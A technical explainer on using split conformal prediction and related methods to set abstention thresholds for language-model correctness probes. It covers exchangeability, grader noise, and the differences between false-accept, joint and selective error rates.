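# Conformal prediction for activation-probe correctness scores and its exchangeability assumption

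## What a correctness probe outputs and what conformal calibration adds

A correctness probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and outputs a score, which is higher when a statement is more likely to be true or an answer more likely to be right. A developer can use this score to decide when a system should answer and when it should abstain (withhold the answer or pass the question to a person), but doing so requires a cut-off. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses examples already known to be correct or incorrect to set a cut-off that keeps a chosen kind of error below a chosen rate. The method doesn't require an accurate probe, but it does require later questions to resemble those examples in a precise sense that statisticians call exchangeability.

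According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published an early form of conformal prediction in 1998, Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the "split" version in 2002, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer gathered the theory into a book in 2005. Linear probes come from a different field, the study of what neural networks encode; *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) credits them to Alain and Bengio. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a language model's internal states to classify statements as true or false. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) traces the present line of work to that paper and adds that later groups got similar performance from a plain linear classifier.

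### Activations, probes and labels

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models that Azizian and colleagues studied, each list has 3,584 numbers. To build a probe, a researcher runs many texts through the model without changing the model, and saves the activation at one layer and one token (usually the last) of each text.

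A linear probe then computes a weighted sum:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and s is the probe score. The points where s equals zero form a plane in the space of activations. The sign of s shows which side of the plane an activation is on, and the magnitude of s grows with the activation's distance from the plane.

The probe's weights are learned from examples with correctness labels. A correctness label marks an answer or statement as right or wrong, based on a reference answer, a human judgment or a grading model. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, put questions to six open models and checked each reply against a reference answer. Azizian and colleagues used a second language model to grade replies. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large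 Language Models*, generated statements from databases of cities, medicines and word meanings, so each statement came with its label. The choice of labelling method matters because a guarantee about "wrong" answers covers only answers that the grader marks wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to methods that replace correctness with a looser test, such as whether the answer is admissible, because an incomplete or misleading response may still pass.

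Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the simplest method of getting weights from labels. They averaged the activations for questions the model answered correctly, did the same for questions it answered incorrectly, and used the difference between the two averages as w. The score is a new activation's position along that direction, measured from the midpoint between the averages. About 160 examples were enough for robust performance, and training on 2,560 matched the result of training on all 48,540. Azizian and colleagues instead used logistic regression, which fits w and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

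### Two tasks under one name

Work on "truth" or "correctness" probes covers two tasks, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

In the first task, the probe classifies a supplied statement as true or false. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" has the same label whichever model processes it, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad could use one set of labelled statements for all 16 models they tested.

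The second task is to predict whether the model's own answer is correct, so the label depends on the model as well as the world. If one model correctly names the country Hungerford is in and another does not, the same question has a different label for each. Azizian and colleagues measured the activation at the end of the finished answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues measured it at the end of the question, before the model began its reply, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also predicts success in advance. A question-only probe estimates how likely the model is to answer correctly, but it cannot check a particular answer. If the system samples its answers at random, a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question receive the same score.

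Some designs fall in between. *LUMOS* (2026) trains its probe on supplied correct answers as positive examples and, where possible, the model's own mistakes as negative ones. Such a probe may partly learn to distinguish supplied text from text the model wrote. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) distinguishes being the correct answer to a question from being true or honest in general, and reports that the training contrast has to target answer correctness explicitly.

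An abstention rule for a system's answers therefore needs labelled examples of those answers, produced the way the deployed system will produce them. Even a large collection of true and false sentences about geography is not a substitute.

### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90% chance

The raw score s can be any real number. A common step is to map it to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), but this does not make the output a probability.

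The sigmoid turns a probe score of 2.2 into 0.90. Doubling every weight and the constant b raises the score to 4.4, which the sigmoid turns into 0.99, although the model and the question are the same. The plane does not move, every example stays on the same side of it, and the ranking of examples does not change. For a probe that only locates a direction or a plane, the scale of the scores is a by-product of how the probe was built.

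AUROC, the usual measure of probe quality, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct example scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for both versions of the probe above and does not reveal the problem. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose AUROC because it depends only on order, and they state that their method does not produce probabilities by default.

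Logistic regression's output has a better claim to being a probability, since training fits the sigmoid's output to the labels. *LUMOS* and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) both interpret the output of such probes as the probability of a correct answer. But a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples closely and still be far more confident on new questions than its accuracy on them justifies. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also note that an uncalibrated output of 0.5 could mean either that the model has no firm information about the statement or that the probe cannot tell true from false in that region.

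A rule such as "answer when the score exceeds 0.9" therefore has no known error rate until somebody counts its errors on labelled examples. Many systems adjust the cut-off until that count looks acceptable, but a cut-off chosen to look good on one sample will tend to look somewhat worse on the next. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds this way on held-out data and explicitly claims no conformal validity for the result. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which studies deliberation among several models rather than probes, compares tuned cut-offs with a conformal one and notes that the tuned ones are not guaranteed to transfer to new data.

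### What the calibration step adds

Split conformal prediction first divides the labelled examples into a training set for the probe and a calibration set used only to set the threshold. The two sets must be separate because a probe tends to fit its training examples too well, so a threshold based on them would be too lenient. Choosing among several probes or layers by their performance on the calibration set undermines the guarantee in the same way.

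Conformal calibration also needs a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a candidate label fits an example according to the probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use exp(−y · s), where s is the probe score and y is +1 for the label "true" and −1 for "false". If a statement has a probe score of 2, the nonconformity score is about 0.14 for "true" and about 7.4 for "false", so "false" fits far worse. If a statement is close to the plane, with a probe score of 0.2, the two values are about 0.8 and 1.2, so neither label fits much better than the other.

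The method computes this score for every calibration example, using its known label, and derives a threshold from these scores, with a small correction for sample size. For a new example, the prediction set contains every label whose nonconformity score does not exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the first statement above would get the set {true}, and the second would get {true, false}, which amounts to "cannot tell". A lower threshold can also leave the set empty. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad have the probe give a verdict only when the set contains exactly one label and abstain otherwise.

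The procedure guarantees that the prediction set contains the correct label with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. This probability is called marginal coverage because it is an average over questions and over the calibration sets that might have been drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that coverage can still fall below the target for one group of questions while exceeding it for another. The guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size and for any distribution of the data.

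The condition is exchangeability, which means the joint distribution of the calibration examples and the test example must be the same in every order. Shuffling 2,000 trivia questions, calibrating on the first 1,000 and testing on the rest satisfies it, because each question was equally likely to land in either half. Independent draws from one distribution also satisfy it, but the method doesn't require independence. Calibrating on 1,000 trivia questions and then testing on a mathematics problem violates it, because the mathematics problem always comes last, and swapping it with the first question would change the joint distribution.

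### A weak probe and a mismatched calibration set

A probe that separates correct answers from incorrect ones poorly is less useful, but its conformal guarantee still holds. The guarantee no longer applies if the calibration examples come from a different population than the answers being scored.

An extreme case shows why. Take a probe whose scores have nothing to do with truth and fall symmetrically around zero, and calibrate it for 90% coverage with the nonconformity score above. About 80% of statements will get the set {true, false}, and the system will abstain on them. The other 20% will get a single label, and half of those labels will be wrong. The correct label is still in the set 90% of the time, as the guarantee requires. At the other extreme, a probe that never put a statement on the wrong side of the plane would return the correct single label for about 90% of statements and an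 empty set for the rest. Coverage is the same for both probes, and the cost of the useless one appears as abstention on 80% of statements instead of 10%. (That half of its few verdicts are wrong is a warning that marginal coverage may not be the error rate a user cares about.)

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions and found that they carried over to other factual questions but did little better than chance on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. A developer who calibrates such a probe on GSM8K and uses it there keeps the guarantee, but the system mostly abstains. If the developer instead keeps the threshold from the trivia questions, there is no guarantee, and the error rate on mathematics could be above or below the target. Azizian and colleagues found that activations cluster first by task and only secondarily by correctness, which suggests that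 moving to a new task could shift nearly all the scores in one direction, past a threshold that was sound for the old task.

They also trained and calibrated the probe on six of seven datasets and tested it on the seventh, aiming for it to endorse no more than 30% of wrong answers. Across test tasks, it endorsed 25% on average, but the 80th percentile was 47%. A low average doesn't help someone who deploys the system on a task where the rate is high. A weak probe alone can't explain the excess. If the calibration examples had come from the test task, a weak probe would have endorsed fewer correct answers, but its expected rate of wrong endorsements would have stayed within the limit.

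A mismatch between calibration and test data also may not increase abstention. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad calibrated a simple linear probe on true and false statements about real cities, then tested it on statements about invented ones, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They expected the probe to abstain, but in the example they show, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it confidently labeled most of the invented statements "true" or "false". The nonconformity score allows this because the farther an activation lies from the probe's separating plane, the better one of the two labels fits, even if the activation resembles nothing in the calibration set.

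## Setting an acceptance threshold by split conformal calibration

The calculation that turns a trained probe into an acceptance rule is short. Assembling the labelled answers takes most of the work and is where most mistakes occur.

### The steps in order

1. Divide the questions at random into a training split and a calibration split, keeping all questions about one fact in the same split.
2. Train the probe on the training split. Choose the layer, the token position and every other setting there too, using a validation portion that the fitting does not touch. After this step, nothing about the probe may change.
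3. Run the system on the calibration questions with the model, prompt and sampling settings that it will use in deployment, and grade every answer as correct or wrong.
4. Compute the probe score of every calibration answer and convert it to a nonconformity score.
5. Sort the n nonconformity scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where α is the target error (0.10, say) and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
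6. Score each new answer with the same probe and compare it with the threshold.

A developer can calibrate on all the answers or on the wrong ones alone, and the choice determines which error the threshold bounds.

### Calibrating on all answers or on wrong answers alone

In the label-set version, each calibration answer contributes the nonconformity score of its own label. With the exponential score introduced earlier, this is exp(−s) for a correct answer and exp(s) for a wrong one, where s is the probe score. The system accepts a new answer only if its prediction set is exactly {correct}, which amounts to a cut-off on the probe score. For example, if the nonconformity threshold is 1.5, the set excludes "wrong" when exp(s) exceeds 1.5, so the system accepts answers with a probe score above ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

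If the system accepts a wrong answer under this rule, the set {correct} does not contain the true label. The coverage guarantee limits the probability of such a miss to at most α, so the label-set version bounds the joint error rate, the probability that the system produces a wrong answer and accepts it.

The wrong-answer version discards the correct calibration answers and sorts the probe scores of the wrong ones, so n counts only wrong answers. A higher probe score means that the label "wrong" fits worse, so the probe score can serve as the nonconformity score. The system accepts a new answer only if its score exceeds the threshold. This bounds the false-accept rate, which is the probability that the system accepts an answer given that the answer is wrong. The rule is one half of what Angelopoulos and colleagues call label-conditional coverage, which uses a separate threshold for each label.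 The developer still needs some correct answers to measure how many of them the rule accepts.

The wrong-answer version depends only on the order of the probe scores, so rescaling them, adding a constant or applying a sigmoid doesn't change its decisions. The label-set version puts correct and wrong answers on one scale, so changing the probe's constant b can change its decisions.

### Why the guarantee holds

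Suppose the calibration split contains 199 wrong answers and the target is 10%. Then k = 0.9 × 200 = 180, and the system accepts only answers that score above the 180th smallest of the 199 scores.

Suppose the model answers a new question incorrectly. With the 199 calibration scores, the new answer's score makes 200, and we assume for now that no two are equal. If the 200 wrong answers are exchangeable, every ordering of their scores is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 200. To be above the threshold, it must exceed at least 180 calibration scores, which means a rank from 181 to 200. The system therefore accepts the new wrong answer with probability 20/200, or 10%.

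For any n and α, as long as k is no larger than n, the same count gives

P(accept | wrong) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α

because k is at least (1 − α)(n + 1). The proof for the label-set version is identical, except that the ranking includes every calibration answer and uses the nonconformity score of its true label.

The argument holds only if the probe is fixed before calibration, so that the same function scores all 200 answers and preserves their exchangeability. The wrong answers must also be exchangeable among themselves. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this follows if the full set of examples is exchangeable, regardless of how many are wrong. A developer can therefore grade 2,000 answers and calibrate on however many wrong ones appear.

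The 10% refers to the share of wrong answers that clear the threshold. The chance that an accepted answer is wrong is a different quantity, the selective error, which also depends on how often the model is right.

### Small calibration sets and tied scores

The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new answer, which also takes a place in the ranking. Suppose a developer has ten wrong answers and picks a cut-off that only one of them exceeds, for an apparent false-accept rate of 10%. A new wrong answer has eleven possible ranks, and two of them are above that cut-off, so the true average rate is 2/11, or 18%. The formula instead gives k = 10, so the system accepts only scores above the highest of the ten, and the rate is 1/11, or 9%.

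With too few wrong answers, k is larger than n and the sorted list has no kth entry. By convention the threshold is then infinite and the system accepts nothing, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless. A finite threshold requires at least 9 wrong answers for a 10% target, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. Collecting wrong answers takes more grading when the model is more accurate. If it answers 90% of questions correctly, collecting 199 wrong answers means grading about 2,000.

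Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, without ties, coverage exceeds its target by at most 1/(n + 1), or half a percentage point for 199 answers. Ties can increase this excess by up to the probability that the new score equals a calibration score. Raw probe scores rarely tie, but rounded scores do, and so do the scores of a question-only probe when a question appears twice.

The guarantee holds even with ties if the system accepts only scores strictly above the threshold. If it also accepts scores equal to the threshold, the guarantee can fail. Suppose rounding gives 40 of the 199 wrong answers the same top score. The 180th smallest score, used as the threshold, is then that top score. A system that accepts scores at or above the threshold would accept all 40, or 20% of the wrong answers, while the strict rule would accept none. A developer who finds the strict rule too cautious can break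 ties at random, which restores the exact rate.

### What a single calibration set delivers

The 10% false-accept rate is an average over calibration sets. A deployed system uses only one calibration set, so the long-run rate at its threshold may be higher or lower than 10%.

If the answers are independent draws from one distribution, the probable size of the deviation is known exactly. Call the coverage of a calibration set the share of future wrong answers that its threshold keeps out. When there are no ties and (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, this coverage varies from one calibration set to another according to

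coverage ~ Beta((1 − α)(n + 1), α(n + 1))

The Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, appears here because the decisions depend only on the ranks of the scores. The scores can therefore be replaced by uniform random numbers without changing any decision, and the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers has a Beta distribution. Its mean is 1 − α and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

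For a 10% target, the standard deviation of the false-accept rate across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points with 99 wrong answers, 2 points with 199 and 1 point with 999. Halving it takes about four times as many wrong answers. With 199, a little under half of all calibration sets give a false-accept rate above 10%, and about 9% give a rate above 13%, so a developer who later measures 12% on fresh questions has not necessarily found a fault.

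Someone who needs the limit to hold for their particular calibration set can use a stricter threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe running the same procedure with a smaller target error rate, chosen using the Beta distribution so that the true error rate has only a small probability of exceeding the original limit. With 199 wrong answers and 95% confidence, this moves the threshold from the 180th smallest score to the 187th. The average false-accept rate falls to 6.5%, but the system also rejects the correct answers that score between the two thresholds. With 999 wrong answers, the average rate would be about 8.5%, so a larger set requires less tightening for the same confidence.

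These figures require independence, but the average guarantee requires only exchangeability. If all the calibration questions share some accidental feature, such as a common author, adding more such questions may not bring a single threshold's error rate closer to its target.

Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data by refitting the probe for every candidate label of every new answer, using all the labelled examples each time. The average guarantee still holds, but Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case in which a share of training sets close to α gives almost no coverage. The score function in that case is highly artificial, and they expect ordinary ones to behave better. For a deployed probe, the split version needs much less computation and has a known distribution of error rates.

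### Mistakes that invalidate the threshold

The threshold can be wrong even if deployment questions come from exactly the same source as the calibration questions.

A developer might calibrate a probe at every layer and keep the one that accepts the most correct answers, but this favours layers where the threshold happened to come out too low. If 32 layers had equally good probes with independent scores, and each were calibrated on 99 wrong answers at a 10% target, the layer with the most lenient threshold would have an expected false-accept rate of about 17%. Scores from neighbouring layers are usually far from independent, so the excess over the target should be smaller in practice, but the conformal guarantee no longer limits it. Choosing between just two candidates is enough to lose the guarantee, and Angelopoulos and colleagues include an exercise on why coverage can fail when someone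 calibrates two models and keeps the one with the lower calibration error. Changing the prompt or the target after looking at the calibration results creates the same problem. Developers can avoid it by making these choices on the validation portion of the training split, or by collecting a fresh calibration set afterwards.

If the same fact appears in both the training and calibration splits, the acceptance threshold can be too low. Suppose the training split contains "The city of Riga is in Latvia" and the calibration split contains "The city of Riga is not in Latvia". The probe may score the negated statement accurately only because it was trained on the original. In deployment, false statements about new facts can then score higher than the calibration set suggests.

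An ordinary held-out test may not reveal this. If a developer splits the statements at random, the test statements share facts with the training split as often as the calibration statements do. The test and calibration statements are then exchangeable, so the measured error rate will look right, but it holds only for further statements about the same facts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoid the problem by assigning each subject–object pair to a single split, which keeps a statement and its negation together.

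Paraphrases within the calibration split cause a different problem: they make the set look larger than it is. Suppose 200 false statements are really five false claims in 40 wordings each, and the probe gives every wording of a claim the same score. For a 10% target, the threshold is the 181st smallest score, which belongs to the highest-scoring claim. A sixth false claim scores above the other five with probability 1/6, so the true rate of accepting false claims is about 17%. A developer can keep one randomly chosen wording per claim and set n to the number of claims.

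**A lenient grader can make the threshold too low.** Wrong answers that it marks as correct are left out of the calibration set, and these are likely to be the plausible ones, which may also have high probe scores. Suppose the model gave 220 wrong answers and the grader marked the 21 with the highest scores as correct. Of the remaining 199, 19 score above the calibrated threshold. The 21 misgraded answers do too, so the system accepts 40 of the 220 wrong answers, or 18%, while the rate computed from the developer's labels is just under 10%.

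### How much the grader can matter: a text-to-SQL experiment

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured the effect of the grader on text-to-SQL systems, which translate a question into a database query and return what the database retrieves. They did not use activation probes. Their system sampled 50 queries per question, grouped those that returned the same result, and answered with a query from the largest group. The confidence score was that group's share of the usable samples. They set the threshold by conformal risk control, an extension of split conformal prediction, to bound the joint error rate at a target of 10%. They tested four specialist models on the 508 questions of the Spider-Realistic benchmark and averaged the results over 200 splits into calibration and test halves.

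The usual grader for such systems runs the generated query and a reference query on the benchmark's one supplied database and passes the answer if the results match. Queries with different meanings can return the same result by chance. In a pilot, 7% of 832 altered reference queries matched the originals on the supplied databases, though every altered query gave a different result on at least one other database. A stricter grader also requires the results to match on 24 to 59 additional databases.

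With the lenient grader, the measured error rate on held-out questions was close to the 10% target, so a developer would have seen nothing wrong. When Liu and colleagues regraded the same decisions strictly, the rate was 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points higher, depending on the model and on how they divided the data. For three of the four models, it was between about 18% and 21%. Using the strict grader both to group and to label the queries brought the strictly graded rate back to about 10%, but the share of questions those three models answered fell by 14 to 18 percentage points. Replacing the confidence score did not remove the gap, which also appeared with five other scores, including two that use only the model's token probabilities and no database.

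The strict grader was not reliable either. Two SQL experts judged 1,028 distinct answers from two of the models without seeing either grader's verdicts. They agreed with each other on whether an answer was correct in 97.9% of cases. The table shows the joint error rate of the threshold calibrated on lenient labels, measured against each source of labels.

| Model | Lenient grader | Strict grader | Experts |
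|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

A stricter grader is therefore not necessarily safer. The strict grader missed much of the error that the experts found for XiYan-32B and overstated the error for Kwai-32B. The experts rejected 15% to 18% of the answers it had accepted, and considered only about 37% of the answers it had rejected to be wrong. Some of these disagreements come from mistakes in the benchmark. One reference query searches for a student named "timmothy" and finds nobody because the database stores "Timmothy", so the grader rejects a model's correct answer, the student's telephone number. Liu and colleagues estimate from a separate expert audit that 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference query, with an interval of 12.2% to 22.8%.

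The strict-grader comparison was preregistered, but the expert-judged error rates come from a later analysis of two models at one random seed. These rates also depend on how one treats questions the experts found ambiguous. Across nine ways of treating them, the expert-judged error rate was 6 to 12 points higher than the rate under the lenient labels.

The size of the effect could be quite different for activation probes and other kinds of question, but the cause still applies because a conformal threshold depends on the grader's labels. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that conformal guarantees remain valid and become more cautious under one kind of label noise, which tends to spread the scores out. This protection does not extend to errors that systematically pass plausible wrong answers.

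A developer can check for this by having people regrade a sample of the calibration answers, including answers that the automatic grader accepted. Liu and colleagues first used an AI reviewer to recheck only the answers that the strict grader had rejected. That recheck could only change grades from wrong to acceptable, so it made the lenient threshold look too cautious for all four models. The expert labels, which also included accepted answers, reversed that finding for the two models they covered.

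## Choosing which error rate the threshold should bound

A "10% error rate" for an acceptance rule could refer to any of several rates, and a threshold that does well on one can do badly on another. The wrong-answer version of calibration bounds the false-accept rate, and the label-set version bounds the joint error rate. People who rely on the answers usually care about the selective error, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but neither version bounds it directly.

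| Rate | Promise | How to calibrate | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal coverage | P(set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α | Split conformal calibration on all labelled answers | Someone who sorts statements into true, false and unclear, and minds both kinds of mistake equally |
| False-accept rate | P(accept, given wrong) ≤ α | Split conformal calibration on wrong answers only | Someone who screens answers without knowing how often the model will be wrong |
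| Joint error rate | P(accept and wrong) ≤ α | Conformal risk control on all labelled answers | An operator with a budget of wrong answers per 1,000 questions asked |
| Selective error | P(wrong, given accept) ≤ α | Binomial confidence bounds on accepted answers | A reader who sees an accepted answer and must decide whether to rely on it |

Three of these rates are linked:

joint error = P(wrong) × false-accept rate = P(accept) × selective error

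Suppose a threshold lets through 10% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones. If the model answers 90% of questions correctly, the joint error is 1% and the selective error is 1.6%. If it answers only 30% correctly, the joint error is 7% and the selective error is 25%. The false-accept rate is 10% in both cases, so that rate alone is little help in judging how far to trust an accepted answer.

### What 90% coverage leaves open

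Suppose a developer calibrates label sets for 90% coverage, and the sets contain the true label for 900 of the next 1,000 questions. Of the 1,000 questions, 600 get the set {correct}, 200 get {incorrect} and 200 get both labels. The system accepts the 600 with the set {correct}.

Coverage is 90% wherever the 100 misses fall, but the selective error depends on where they fall. A set with both labels cannot miss, so the misses are all among the other 800 questions. If they are all among the 600 accepted answers, 100 of those answers are wrong and the selective error is 16.7%. If they are all among the 200 answers labelled {incorrect}, every accepted answer is right, but the system has withheld 100 right answers.

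In the first case the joint error is 10%. The false-accept rate also depends on the undecided answers. If half of those are wrong, there are 400 wrong answers in total, and the system has accepted a quarter of them.

The selective error does have a general limit. The label-set version keeps the joint error at or below α, and dividing by the acceptance rate gives

P(wrong | accept) ≤ α / P(accept)

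With α at 10% and an acceptance rate of 60%, the limit is 16.7%, so the example above is the worst case. The limit rises to 50% at an acceptance rate of 20%, and at 10% or below it is at least 100%, so it excludes no error rate.

A developer who wants a selective error of at most 5% while accepting 60% of questions would need to set α to 3%. The stricter threshold will lower the acceptance rate, so the developer has to check again that α divided by the acceptance rate is at most 5%. Measuring the acceptance rate requires no labels. But both probabilities in the formula are averages over calibration sets, so the bound is not guaranteed for any particular threshold.

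### Bounding the joint error with conformal risk control

The label-set version bounds the joint error only indirectly, because some of the misses it permits are right answers given the label {incorrect}, which do not count towards the joint error. If 40 of the 100 misses above were of this kind, the joint error would be 6%, and the system would reject more answers than a 10% limit requires.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) removes this waste by letting the developer choose which error to bound. A loss function assigns a number to each decision, and the method keeps the expected loss on a new example below α. For the joint error, the loss is 1 if the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. If the loss is instead 1 whenever a prediction set misses the true label, the method gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction.

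Let m be the number of wrong calibration answers that a threshold would accept, out of n calibration answers in total. The developer picks the lowest threshold for which

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration answers and a 5% target, m + 1 can be at most 50, so the system may accept at most 49 wrong calibration answers.

We can see why this works by first supposing that the developer also knows the new answer's label. The developer could then pick the lowest threshold that lets through at most 50 wrong answers among all 1,000. By exchangeability, the new answer is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is one of the wrong answers let through is at most 5%. In practice the developer does not know the label, so they count the new answer as a wrong one that gets through, which adds the "+ 1". The resulting threshold is at least as high as the one chosen with the label.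 It therefore accepts no answer that the other would reject, and the 5% bound still holds.

This last step requires a loss that cannot increase as the rule becomes stricter. The joint error meets the requirement. The method is also not very cautious: for independent answers with continuous scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), or 4.8% in this example. (For the joint error, this assumes that the model makes enough mistakes for the limit to matter.)

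The joint error can be low even when most accepted answers are wrong. A system that accepts answers to 5% of questions meets a 5% target even if all of those answers are wrong.

### Conformal abstention on a language model

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied conformal risk control to Google's Gemini Pro. Their confidence score came from repeated sampling, not activations. For each question, they generated one answer without randomness and ten more with it, then prompted the model to count how many of the ten agreed with the first. The score was the expected count, computed from the probability the model assigned to each possible count.

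One test of the method used Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. With a 10% target and 3,200 calibration questions, the joint error was 8.2% and the system abstained on 11.7% of questions. Using the log-probability of the answer as the score gave a similar joint error, 8.4%, but the system abstained on 21.9% of questions.

Dividing each joint error by the acceptance rate gives a selective error of about 9.3% for the agreement score and 10.8% for the log-probability score. The system using the log-probability score stayed within its 10% limit even though more than 10% of the answers it gave were wrong.

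Small calibration sets made the method abstain much more often. With 15 calibration questions and a 10% target, the formula permits no accepted errors, and the system abstained on about half of the test questions.

The labels add some uncertainty to these figures. Gemini Pro also graded the long answers, by rating their similarity to a reference answer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand and chose a similarity cut-off that mislabelled four of them. They show that, in expectation, the true error rate is then at most 5 percentage points above the measured one. A measured joint error of 8.2% could therefore mean a true rate of about 13%.

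They also tested variants that aim to keep the joint error below the limit for 95% of calibration sets, instead of on average. With 3,200 questions, a confidence bound suited to yes-or-no losses gave a joint error of 8.6%, while a more general bound gave 4.1% because it was needlessly strict.

With ten questions, one of these variants had an average joint error of 12.3%, above the limit. By that variant's own formula, even ten correct answers out of ten would only bound the error at 34%, so no threshold should have passed. The software seems to have answered when it should have abstained. Anyone who builds such a rule has to specify what happens when no threshold qualifies.

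### Why selective error needs a different method

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* argues that selective error is more useful than joint error, since a user can see whether the system answered. Selective error is also harder to bound, because a stricter threshold can increase it. Suppose a system accepts 20 answers and the only wrong one has the highest score, so the selective error is 5%. If the developer raises the threshold until only the top five answers remain, the selective error rises to 20%. For losses that can rise in this way, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control can miss its target by an arbitrary amount.

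Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used a different kind of guarantee for image classifiers. It applies to the threshold in use and fails for at most a chosen share δ of calibration sets.

For a threshold fixed in advance, the calculation is a standard one. Suppose the threshold accepts m calibration answers, of which k are wrong. If the answers are independent draws, k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The upper limit b on the selective error is the solution of

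P(Binomial(m, b) ≤ k) = δ

If the true error rate were above b, the probability of seeing so few errors among the m accepted answers would be less than δ. When there are no errors, b is the solution of (1 − b)^m = δ. A 5% limit at 95% confidence therefore requires at least 59 accepted answers, since 0.95^59 is 4.85% and 0.95^58 is 5.10%. If one answer is wrong, the developer needs 93 accepted answers, and if two are wrong, 124. A 1% limit at the same confidence requires 299 accepted answers with no errors.

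These numbers count accepted answers only. A system that accepts 60% of questions needs about 100 graded answers to obtain 59 accepted ones.

### Testing many thresholds

Developers usually prefer to try several thresholds and keep the one that accepts the most answers, but a bad threshold can pass by luck, just as a bad layer can when choosing among calibrated layers.

Suppose a developer tests 20 thresholds at 95% confidence, and all of them have a selective error slightly above the limit. Each has a nearly 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%. In practice the tests share most of their answers, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

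*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing a threshold as multiple hypothesis testing. The null hypothesis for each candidate threshold is that its error rate exceeds the limit, and the developer computes a p-value for each one. For selective error, if k of the m accepted answers are wrong, the p-value can be the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate were exactly at the limit. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe. The developer then needs a procedure that keeps the chance of approving any threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit below δ.

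The simplest procedure is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds and δ at 5%, each threshold must be tested at 0.25%. This raises the minimum number of accepted answers needed to certify a 5% error limit from 59 to 117.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem. The developer orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, usually from strict to lenient, then tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve a bad threshold only if the earliest bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

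If the sequence starts at a very strict threshold, that threshold might accept only 30 calibration answers. Even if all 30 are right, a 5% error rate would produce that result 21% of the time (0.95^30), so the test fails and the procedure stops without approving any threshold. The sequence should therefore start at a threshold likely to accept well over 59 answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version with several starting points, which splits δ among them.

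Once the procedure approves a set of thresholds, the developer can choose any of them, and can reuse the calibration data to make the choice. The guarantee assumes that the draws are independent, not just exchangeable.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use binary search to choose a threshold, so they test only about log₂ m thresholds, where m here is the total number of calibration examples, and divide δ by the number of thresholds tested. They calibrated on about 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, with δ at 0.1%. With a target error rate of 1%, the classifier accepted 78.6% of test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a 5% target, it accepted 96.0% and was wrong on 4.86% of those.

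Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that the halving search may not find a threshold that meets the target, since selective error can go up and down as the threshold changes. The algorithm returns an upper limit on that error with its threshold, so a user can see when the search has missed the target. The errors found at one threshold also determine which threshold the search tries next, but Geifman and El-Yaniv treat each threshold as fixed in their proof sketch. Dividing δ by the total number of candidate thresholds would be safer.

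### A 2026 method for language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the binomial approach to question answering. Its theorem assumes K thresholds chosen before calibration. The developer computes an upper limit on the selective error at each one, using δ/K in place of δ, and keeps the most lenient threshold whose limit is at or below the target. If none qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

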